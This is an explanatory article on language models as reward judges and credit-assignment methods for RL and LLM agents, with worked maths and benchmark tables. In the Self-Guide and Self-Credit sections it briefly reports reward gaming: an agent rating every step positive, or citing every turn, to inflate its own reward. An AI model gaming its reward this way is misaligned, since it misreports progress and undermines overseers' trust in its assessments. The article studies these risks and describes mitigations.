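In MetaWorld's sweeping task, where PaliGemma judged images of a robot arm, agents trained on its preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on captions describing the task's images at 16.03, which they took as a sign that it didn't understand the images.

Hints in the prompt were enough for the altered Wordle game, but for the sweeping task, Klissarov and colleagues fine-tuned the judge to predict GPT-4o's captions for images of the task. A few passes through about 100 images were enough for a large gain.

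The captions described what was in each image, not which of two images showed more progress, so PaliGemma's main problem was probably recognising the scene. Once it could do that, its existing knowledge was enough to judge which situation was better.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's other abilities, and a model that judges progress relies on its general knowledge. Klissarov and colleagues tested PaliGemma after fine-tuning on four standard tests of reasoning about images. Its scores fell only marginally overall, and they rose on AI2D, a test about diagrams.

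Klissarov and colleagues compared this with training PaliGemma to control the robot directly by imitating expert demonstrations. Whenever that training significantly improved the model's performance on the task, the model lost previous knowledge. This is probably because the model already produces ordinary text, such as captions, but needs a new set of output codes for robot movements. The researchers add that training the model to act may still be better if only performance on the robot task matters.

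A fine-tuned judge can do well on test examples and still mislead an agent. One of Huang and colleagues' models learned from 80,000 examples of expert play in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. On test data, about 98% of the behaviour it marked as correct was correct. Agents trained on its rewards still did badly, because they reached situations unlike those in the expert recordings. Out-of-date labels cause the same problem, and more recordings of experts won't necessarily fix it.

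### A key that opens nothing

Suppose a DoorKey room contains a yellow door, a matching yellow key and a useless blue key, and the judge gives a score of 0.3 for holding either key. The agent can carry only one object, so an agent holding the blue key must drop it to take the yellow one.

With direct reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, holding the blue key forever is worth 3. If the agent swaps keys, it receives nothing while its hands are empty, then 0.3 per step with the yellow key and 0.6 per step once the door is open. Suppose it is empty-handed for $k$ steps and opens the door five steps after picking up the yellow key. Ignoring the reward at the goal, the swap is worth

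$$3 \times 0.9^k\,(1 + 0.9^5) \approx 4.77 \times 0.9^k$$

This is less than 3 whenever $k$ is more than 4, so the agent does better to keep the useless key. Under potential-based shaping, the best policy is still to reach the goal. But dropping the blue key gives a reward of −0.3, so the right move looks like a mistake until the agent learns what follows.

No published experiment seems to have tested a decoy key on an agent trained on a language model's preferences. The closest test uses a language model as the player instead of the judge. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, in MiniGrid mazes that it could see in full. When the model needed a key to unlock a door, it succeeded in all 100 attempts.

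They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its unnecessary moves went towards the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 75.5% in an identical maze without the key, but with about 100 attempts in each maze, the gap could be due to chance.

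Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which may have drawn attention to the key. If a judge has the same association, querying it more often would not help, because it would prefer the useless key every time.

### False rewards and missed rewards

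Huang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that misleading rewards can be worse than none. They supplemented the sparse reward with rewards for following a written walkthrough in Montezuma's Revenge (an Atari game), a MiniGrid task in which the agent must touch objects in a given order, and Crafter. The scores below combine the success rates on all steps of the walkthrough.

| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
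|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity of the current frame to the instruction | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity of recent frames to the instruction | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents with either similarity reward did worse than agents with no added reward in MiniGrid and Crafter, and no better in Montezuma's Revenge. The first aim in Montezuma's Revenge is to take a key and leave the room, but agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. Part of the failure in Crafter came instead from its walkthrough, which was a fixed list of steps towards mining a diamond and had no instructions for zombie attacks.

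To find out which errors do the most damage, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with rewards based on the game's internal data. One version left out some of the correct rewards, and the other kept them all but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at wrong locations across part of the map. The false rewards did more harm than the missing ones. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) had reached the same conclusion by randomly changing correct rewards. Performance fell sharply as false rewards became more common, while missed rewards did much less damage.

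If the agent misses a reward at the door, it can still learn from the goal reward that the door matters. A false reward draws the agent back to the wrong place, where it collects more false rewards. But comparisons at the same error rate involve many more false rewards than missed ones. If one step in a 200-step episode deserves a reward, a 10% error rate produces about 20 false rewards and 0.1 missed ones on average, so a single false reward may not be much worse than a single missed one.

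Since false rewards are the larger problem, a judge should give a reward only when its confidence is high. *VLAW* (2026) describes a fine-tuned vision-language model that too often answered "yes" when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false successes among 40 attempts that people had checked.

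Huang and colleagues' own remedy, BiMI, also requires a high similarity score, and it gives the reward only once per instruction. It then subtracts the share of recent steps on which the instruction seemed to be fulfilled. If the model classifies the agent as climbing a ladder on 30% of recent steps, the reward for climbing it falls from 1 to 0.7. With rewards based on the current frame, BiMI raised the MiniGrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 and the Montezuma score from 0.142 to 0.162, but lowered the Crafter score from 9.4 to 7.95. Adding the novelty bonus raised the Montezuma score to 0.267, well above the 0.174 for the bonus alone. In MiniGrid, the same combination was barely better than the bonus alone.

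Even correct intermediate rewards can slow learning if there is another way to reach the goal. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (2023) tested an ideal reward for following instructions, one of which was to climb down a ladder. An agent with a novelty bonus discovered it could jump off a cliff instead. In hard environments, agents with the ideal reward sometimes learned more slowly than those with the novelty bonus, because they had to find one of the few solutions that matched the instructions.

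### Limiting the influence of wrong guidance

Bad guidance does less lasting harm when the task is easy enough for the agent to recover. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) gave MiniGrid agents advice about actions instead of rewards. The worst advice did not depend on whether the agent was carrying anything, so it might include trying the door before fetching the key. On the two easier tasks, agents with bad, good and very good advice reached similar returns within a million steps. The quality of the advice mainly affected how quickly they improved at first.

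A small weight also limits the damage. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues kept their subgoal rewards small because a larger weight made agents depend too much on subgoals that were often wrong. But a small weight also weakens correct guidance. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) presents a more selective method, ROSA, which learns when to apply a shaping reward. In a test maze, ROSA learned to ignore a large area that was new to the agent but contained no reward, while a novelty bonus kept drawing the agent into it. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a language model's preferences.

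A third approach lets the guidance fade. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *MIRA*, store a language model's suggested subgoals and actions along with the agent's own best attempts. They compare each new action with this store to get a utility $U_t$, which is high when the action resembles a promising stored one. The agent then learns from an adjusted advantage,

$$\tilde A_t = \eta_t A_t + \xi_t U_t$$

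where $A_t$ is the usual estimate. During training, $\eta_t$ rises to 1 and $\xi_t$ falls to 0, so the language model has a strong influence early on and none at the end. The system also discards suggestions in which the model has low confidence, and replaces stored attempts when the agent finds better ones. MIRA learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning and did about as well as methods that consult a language model continually.

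Fading out the language model's influence would eventually remove the reward for a useless key, but an agent used to carrying that key would still have to explore to find the right one. Fading would not fix the oracle task, because the agent would still have the flawed task reward and the skills to exploit it.

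## Progress rewards for training language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far were small networks that learned a task from scratch, but the agent can also be a language model. It might search the web, shop online or do household tasks in a text simulator. In each turn, it reads the latest observation, then writes some reasoning and an action. Zhang puts a typical run at 10 to more than 100 turns. The reward usually arrives only at the end, so these agents face the same credit-assignment problem as the DoorKey agents, even though they start with general knowledge, such as what keys are for.

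### The same credit for every turn

Many researchers train these agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward $R$ with the rest of the group:

$$A^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Giving every turn in an attempt the same advantage avoids training a value function, which would be a second large network, but it doesn't distinguish one turn from another.

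Suppose an agent has to buy a blue kettle and makes eight attempts. In four of them, it searches for "blue kettle" and opens the right product. It selects blue and succeeds in two of these, but in the other two it doesn't choose a colour and buys a white kettle. In the remaining four attempts, it searches for "kitchen" and buys something else. If success earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every turn in a successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and every turn in a failed one gets −0.58. Training on an attempt that ended with a white kettle therefore discourages the good search as much as the failure to select blue.

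The credit is still roughly right on average. Across the group, the good search receives $2 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58 = 2.31$, so training favours it. But much of the signal cancels out, and in a run of 50 turns, most of the credit and blame goes to turns that made no difference. The agent needs many attempts to average out this noise.

Several methods from 2026 use a language model's judgement to give some turns more credit than others. The ones described here use written advice, probabilities, lists of important turns or simple ratings, whereas Motif collects preference labels for pairs of situations.

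### Advice written afterwards

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) presents RICL, a method that converts written advice into numerical credit. After an attempt, a language model called the reflector reads one state, the action the agent took there and everything that followed. It writes advice for that state, for example to pick up the green key before approaching the grey box. The researchers add this advice to the agent's prompt and measure how the probability of each action changes.

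If $\pi_0$ is the agent's policy without the advice and $\pi'$ is its policy with the advice, the estimated advantage is

$$\hat A(s,a) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)} + \log Z(s)\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $\log Z(s)$ is the same for every action in the state. For example, if the advice raises the probability of moving left from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of moving right from 0.6 to 0.2, the log ratios are +0.69 and −1.10. The researchers average these estimates over several attempts.

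The formula reverses a standard policy update, which multiplies each action's old probability by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescales the results. RICL assumes that good advice has the same effect as one such update, then computes the advantages that would produce that effect. The researchers prove that for any two policies, some reward function makes these advantages correct. The guarantee is weak because it also covers bad advice, for which the matching reward function may have little to do with the task.

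The estimates therefore have to be tested for accuracy. Zhang argues that a judge's credit is only a proxy until someone checks it against what happens when the agent acts differently. The RICL researchers checked their estimates in a corridor of ten cells, with a key at the left end and a door at the right. The agent can move left or right, pick up the key or unlock the door. The task is small enough that they could calculate every action's true advantage for comparison. With about 10 attempts per estimate, RICL was as accurate as Monte Carlo estimation with about 1,000.

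This test trains no agent, so it gives clearer evidence about credit assignment than the MiniGrid learning curves do. But the comparison favours the reflector, which can criticise an attempt that never reaches the door, while Monte Carlo estimation provides no signal until some attempts get there. Monte Carlo estimates are also noisy, and fetching a key to open a door is a very familiar plan to a language model.

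In a second test in the corridor, the researchers showed a language model 1,000 attempts and asked it to name the critical step in each. The model identified picking up the key, but missed an earlier point where the agent had to choose to go towards the key. This point was critical only because the agent often chose wrongly there. RICL detected the point because it measures how much the agent's behaviour needs to change. CALM, which checks whether a single move achieved a subgoal, would probably have missed it too.

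To train an agent, the researchers move its policy part of the way towards the advised one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_0(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi'(a\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

RICOL was tested on four tasks from BabyAI, a collection of grid worlds in which the agent follows instructions to reach objects, pick them up or open doors. The agent was the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and the reflector was GPT-4o mini. RICOL matched a small network trained from scratch with nearly 50 times fewer steps. It also used about 10 times fewer steps than a language model of similar size trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The trained agent wasn't simply copying the reflector, since it did better than GPT-4o mini, which succeeded at most 40% of the time on any of the tasks.

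Part of the final success rate comes from a second stage of training on the real task reward, which follows RICOL's schedule. The step counts also leave out the compute used to write advice for every state. On the two tasks with longer episodes, RICOL took nearly ten hours on two data-centre GPUs, while the small network took less than four hours on one gaming GPU. RICOL is therefore most useful when environment steps are slow or expensive to collect.

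Training with RICOL still worked when the researchers replaced the reflector with simple messages telling the agent to keep or change its action, and only 70% of those messages were right. A method that assigned credit to whole attempts according to their reward did well only on the task of going to an object, where the untrained agent already succeeded 25% of the time.

### Scoring actions once the outcome is known

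Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, have the agent judge its own actions. Their method, HCAPO, builds on a 2019 idea called hindsight credit assignment, which compares how likely an action is among successful attempts with how likely it is overall:

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{h(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

In the kettle example, the agent makes the good search in half of all attempts and in every successful one, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference to the chance of success.

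To estimate the numerator, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and has the same model calculate how probable its earlier action now looks. The model doesn't have to write anything, so this takes only 8.3% of training time. The result is a hindsight score $p_t$, based on the average log-probability of the words in the action. HCAPO then calculates

$$\rho_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{p_t}{\bar p},\,0.8,\,1.2\right), \qquad Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R, \qquad A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \omega\,\frac{Q_t-\mu_Q}{\sigma_Q}$$

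Here $\bar p$ is the average score over the attempt, the clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, and $\omega$ is a weight, normally 1. Within the group, $Q_t$ has mean $\mu_Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Q$. In successful attempts, HCAPO drops the second term of the advantage when it is negative.

The denominator is a questionable shortcut. The original ratio divides by the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome, but HCAPO divides by the average score of all the actions in the attempt. Suppose this knowledge raises the probability of the good search from 0.3 to 0.6 and leaves that of clicking "buy" at 0.9. The true ratios are 2 and 1. If these are the only two turns, the average is 0.75, and HCAPO's ratios are 0.8 and 1.2, so the obvious click gets more credit than the important search. (This leaves out a temperature setting that narrows the gap without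 changing the order.)

HCAPO also can't recognise the good search in a failed attempt. Failure has a reward of 0, so $Q_t$ is 0 whatever the ratio.

On ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 91.4% of the time when trained with HCAPO and 77.6% with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded 73.8% of the time with HCAPO and 66.1% with GRPO. But GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state using only the outcomes of the attempts, scored 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. HCAPO's advantage over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between HCAPO runs. On questions that required a search engine, HCAPO averaged 48.3% and GiGPO 47.2%.

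Some of HCAPO's gain may come from the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.95$, being eight steps closer to the end raises $Q_t$ by a factor of 1.51, slightly more than moving the clipped ratio from its minimum to its maximum (1.2/0.8 = 1.5). The discount also favours shorter attempts, which could help explain why WebShop runs averaged about 5.8 steps with HCAPO and 7.8 with GRPO. When Tan and colleagues raised $\omega$ from 0 to 1, success on ALFWorld with a smaller model rose steadily from 72.8% to 87.0%. But $\omega$ scales the discount and the ratio together, so measuring how much the model's judgement adds would have required a comparison with the ratio fixed at 1.

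Tan and colleagues noticed that the model readily credited the last action, such as cleaning an object, but sometimes gave low scores to the steps that made it possible, such as going to the right location. They averaged each $Q_t$ with the next one, which passes credit back by one step. This raised success on ALFWorld to 96.9% with the 7-billion-parameter model but barely changed it with the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

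### The same ratio without a judge

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that the hindsight ratio can be calculated without a language model's judgement. By Bayes' rule, it equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. If $\Phi(s)$ is the probability of eventual success from state $s$, and the action always leads to the same next state $s'$, then

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}, \qquad \text{credit} = \log\Phi(s') - \log\Phi(s)$$

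The good search for a kettle raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, again a ratio of 2. The credit has the form of undiscounted potential-based shaping, with the log-probability of success as the potential.

GraphHCA estimates the probabilities from the attempts that GRPO already collects. It merges identical states from different attempts into a graph and repeatedly applies

$$\hat\Phi(s) = 0.95\sum_a \hat q(a\mid s)\,\hat\Phi(s'_a)$$

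where $\hat q(a\mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ on which the agent took action $a$. Successful end states have a value of 1 and failed ones 0. This works like TD learning, except that GraphHCA repeats the updates until the estimates settle. Values below 0.01 count as 0.01 so that the logarithm stays finite. The method then standardises the credit among all actions taken from the same state and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

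In the kettle example, the standardised credit is +1 for the good search and −1 for the bad one. A failed attempt with the good search therefore gets $-0.58 + 1 = +0.42$ for that turn, while the mistake with the colour gets $-0.58 - 1 = -1.58$. GraphHCA can separate the two because other attempts made the same search and succeeded.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
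|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reported by Tan and colleagues | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| HCAPO with smoothing | 87.2% | 96.9% | – | – |
| GRPO, reported by Zhu and colleagues | 71.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 75.4% |
| GiGPO, reported by Zhu and colleagues | 89.5% | 93.8% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% | 81.3% | 82.4% |

Zhu and colleagues compare GraphHCA with HCAPO's original figures, which don't include smoothing. With smoothing, HCAPO matches GraphHCA on ALFWorld for the larger model. The WebShop comparison isn't reliable because the two papers' results for GRPO differ by 7 to 9 points, and HCAPO's score with the larger model is below the GRPO score that Zhu and colleagues report. GraphHCA still did at least as well as HCAPO in every comparison, and its calculations took 0.062% of training time, so a language-model judge doesn't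 seem necessary on these tasks.

On Sokoban, where the agent saw images of a 6-by-6 grid, GraphHCA succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for GiGPO and 71.1% for GRPO.

These benchmarks suit the method because states recur across attempts. If a state appears only once, GraphHCA gives the action taken there no credit beyond GRPO's. If all eight attempts fail, every estimated probability is zero, so the agent learns nothing from them.

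### Citing the turns that mattered

In open-ended research, two attempts rarely pass through the same state. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent list its own important turns. When the conversation gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary that ends by citing the few decisive turns. The training program then checks these citations against other attempts at the same question. It treats two differently worded searches as equivalent if they return mostly the same documents.

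For a cited turn, let $n_+$ and $n_-$ be the numbers of successful and failed attempts that cite an equivalent turn. The method multiplies the GRPO advantage $A$ by

$$w = \begin{cases} 2.5 & \text{if } A>0,\ n_-=0 \text{ and } n_+\ge 2\\ 1 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } n_->0\\ 1.5 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ otherwise}\\ 1.5,\text{ falling to }1 & \text{if } A<0,\ n_+=0 \text{ and } n_-\ge 2\\ 1 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ otherwise}\end{cases}$$

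The penalty for repeated failures falls to 1 during training to allow more exploration later. Turns that the agent doesn't cite keep a weight of 1.

If the kettle agent cited its searches and its choices of colour, selecting blue would get $2.5 \times 1.73 = 4.33$, and forgetting to choose a colour would initially get $1.5 \times (-0.58) = -0.87$. The good search appears in both successful and failed attempts, so its weight is 1 and it still gets −0.58 in the failures. No weight is negative, so Self-Credit can't turn negative credit into positive credit. It may also undervalue steps that are necessary but not sufficient. In DoorKey, for example, picking up the key would lose its extra credit if even one failed attempt cited it.

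Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents answer difficult questions by searching a fixed set of documents. The last three rows show altered versions of Self-Credit.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| GiGPO | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| SUPO (summaries, equal credit for all turns) | 32.1% | 36.9% |
| ECHO (agent selects which turns to remember) | 32.1% | 41.4% |
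| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |
| Random turns in place of cited ones | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| All turns in place of cited ones | 27.7% | 42.2% |
| No penalty for repeated failures | 26.5% | 34.9% |

The agent's citations clearly help the smaller model, since replacing them with all turns lowers its accuracy by 12.9 points. The larger model loses 4.8 points, which is four questions on a test set of only 83. The results for the altered versions also seem to come mostly from single runs, since each corresponds to a whole number of questions.

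Comparing outcomes across attempts matters at least as much. Without the penalty for repeated failures, the smaller model searched excessively and didn't learn to commit to an answer. The agent's judgement alone is therefore not enough, even though its citations are fairly good. Measured against Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels of the important turns, the larger model's citations had an F1 score of 71.7, compared with 60.1 for citing every turn and 44.7 for citing turns at random.

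On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing, Self-Credit raised a small Gemma 4 model's accuracy from 23.4% before training to 39.2%, while GRPO raised it to 34.3% and GiGPO lowered it to 13.3%. GiGPO's result suggests that matching states may work badly in open-ended tasks, though nobody seems to have tested GraphHCA on such tasks.

### When the agent is its own judge

HCAPO and Self-Credit both use one model as agent and judge. This removes the need for a second model, and the judge stays current as the agent's behaviour changes. But the judge shares the agent's misunderstandings, and training may teach the agent to produce favourable judgements. For instance, a Self-Credit agent could cite every turn, which is one reason Yin and colleagues check citations against other attempts.

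Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, take self-judgement further. In their method, Self-Guide, the agent rates its latest step as positive, neutral or negative before choosing the next action. The ratings are worth +0.1, 0 and −0.1, and they add to the task reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_t r_t$$

GRPO then uses this total for the whole attempt, so every turn still gets the same advantage. The ratings can give a promising failure a higher advantage than a hopeless one, but they don't give the good turns in an attempt more credit than the bad ones.

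| Method | What the language model judges | Judge | Signal when every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICOL | What the agent should have done in each state | Separate model | Yes, for each turn |
| HCAPO | How likely an action looks after success | The agent | No |
| Self-Credit | Which turns were decisive | The agent | No |
| Self-Guide | Whether the latest step made progress | The agent | Yes, for the whole attempt |
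| GraphHCA | Nothing | None | No |

The Self-Guide paper also cites a method that learns rewards for each step from preferences between whole attempts. This method is closer to Motif's design than anything in the table.

An agent trained with Self-Guide can cheat by rating every step as positive to raise its own reward. If success is worth 1, twenty positive ratings at full weight are worth 2. Wang and colleagues limit this risk by changing the weight $\lambda$ during training. It is 0 for the first 40 updates, rises to 1 by update 50, and falls back to 0 between updates 70 and 80.

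The schedule makes a large difference. On WebShop, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded 32.0% of the time with plain GRPO and 49.2% when it wrote ratings but received no reward for them. Rewarding the ratings on schedule raised this to 56.3%, while rewarding them at full weight from the start lowered it to 39.7%. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore came from assessing progress before acting, and rewarding the ratings hurt performance until the agent had learned to make them well.

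Wang and colleagues also tried training the small model in advance to imitate a much larger model's ratings. Its ratings improved, but using them as a reward made later training unstable. They attribute the instability to the difference between the recorded attempts the small model had learned from and the agent's new behaviour. Motif-style labels go out of date for the same reason. RICOL's judge also stays fixed, yet it worked well. One reason may be that it sees how each attempt continued before giving advice, whereas Self-Guide has to judge a step before its consequences are known.
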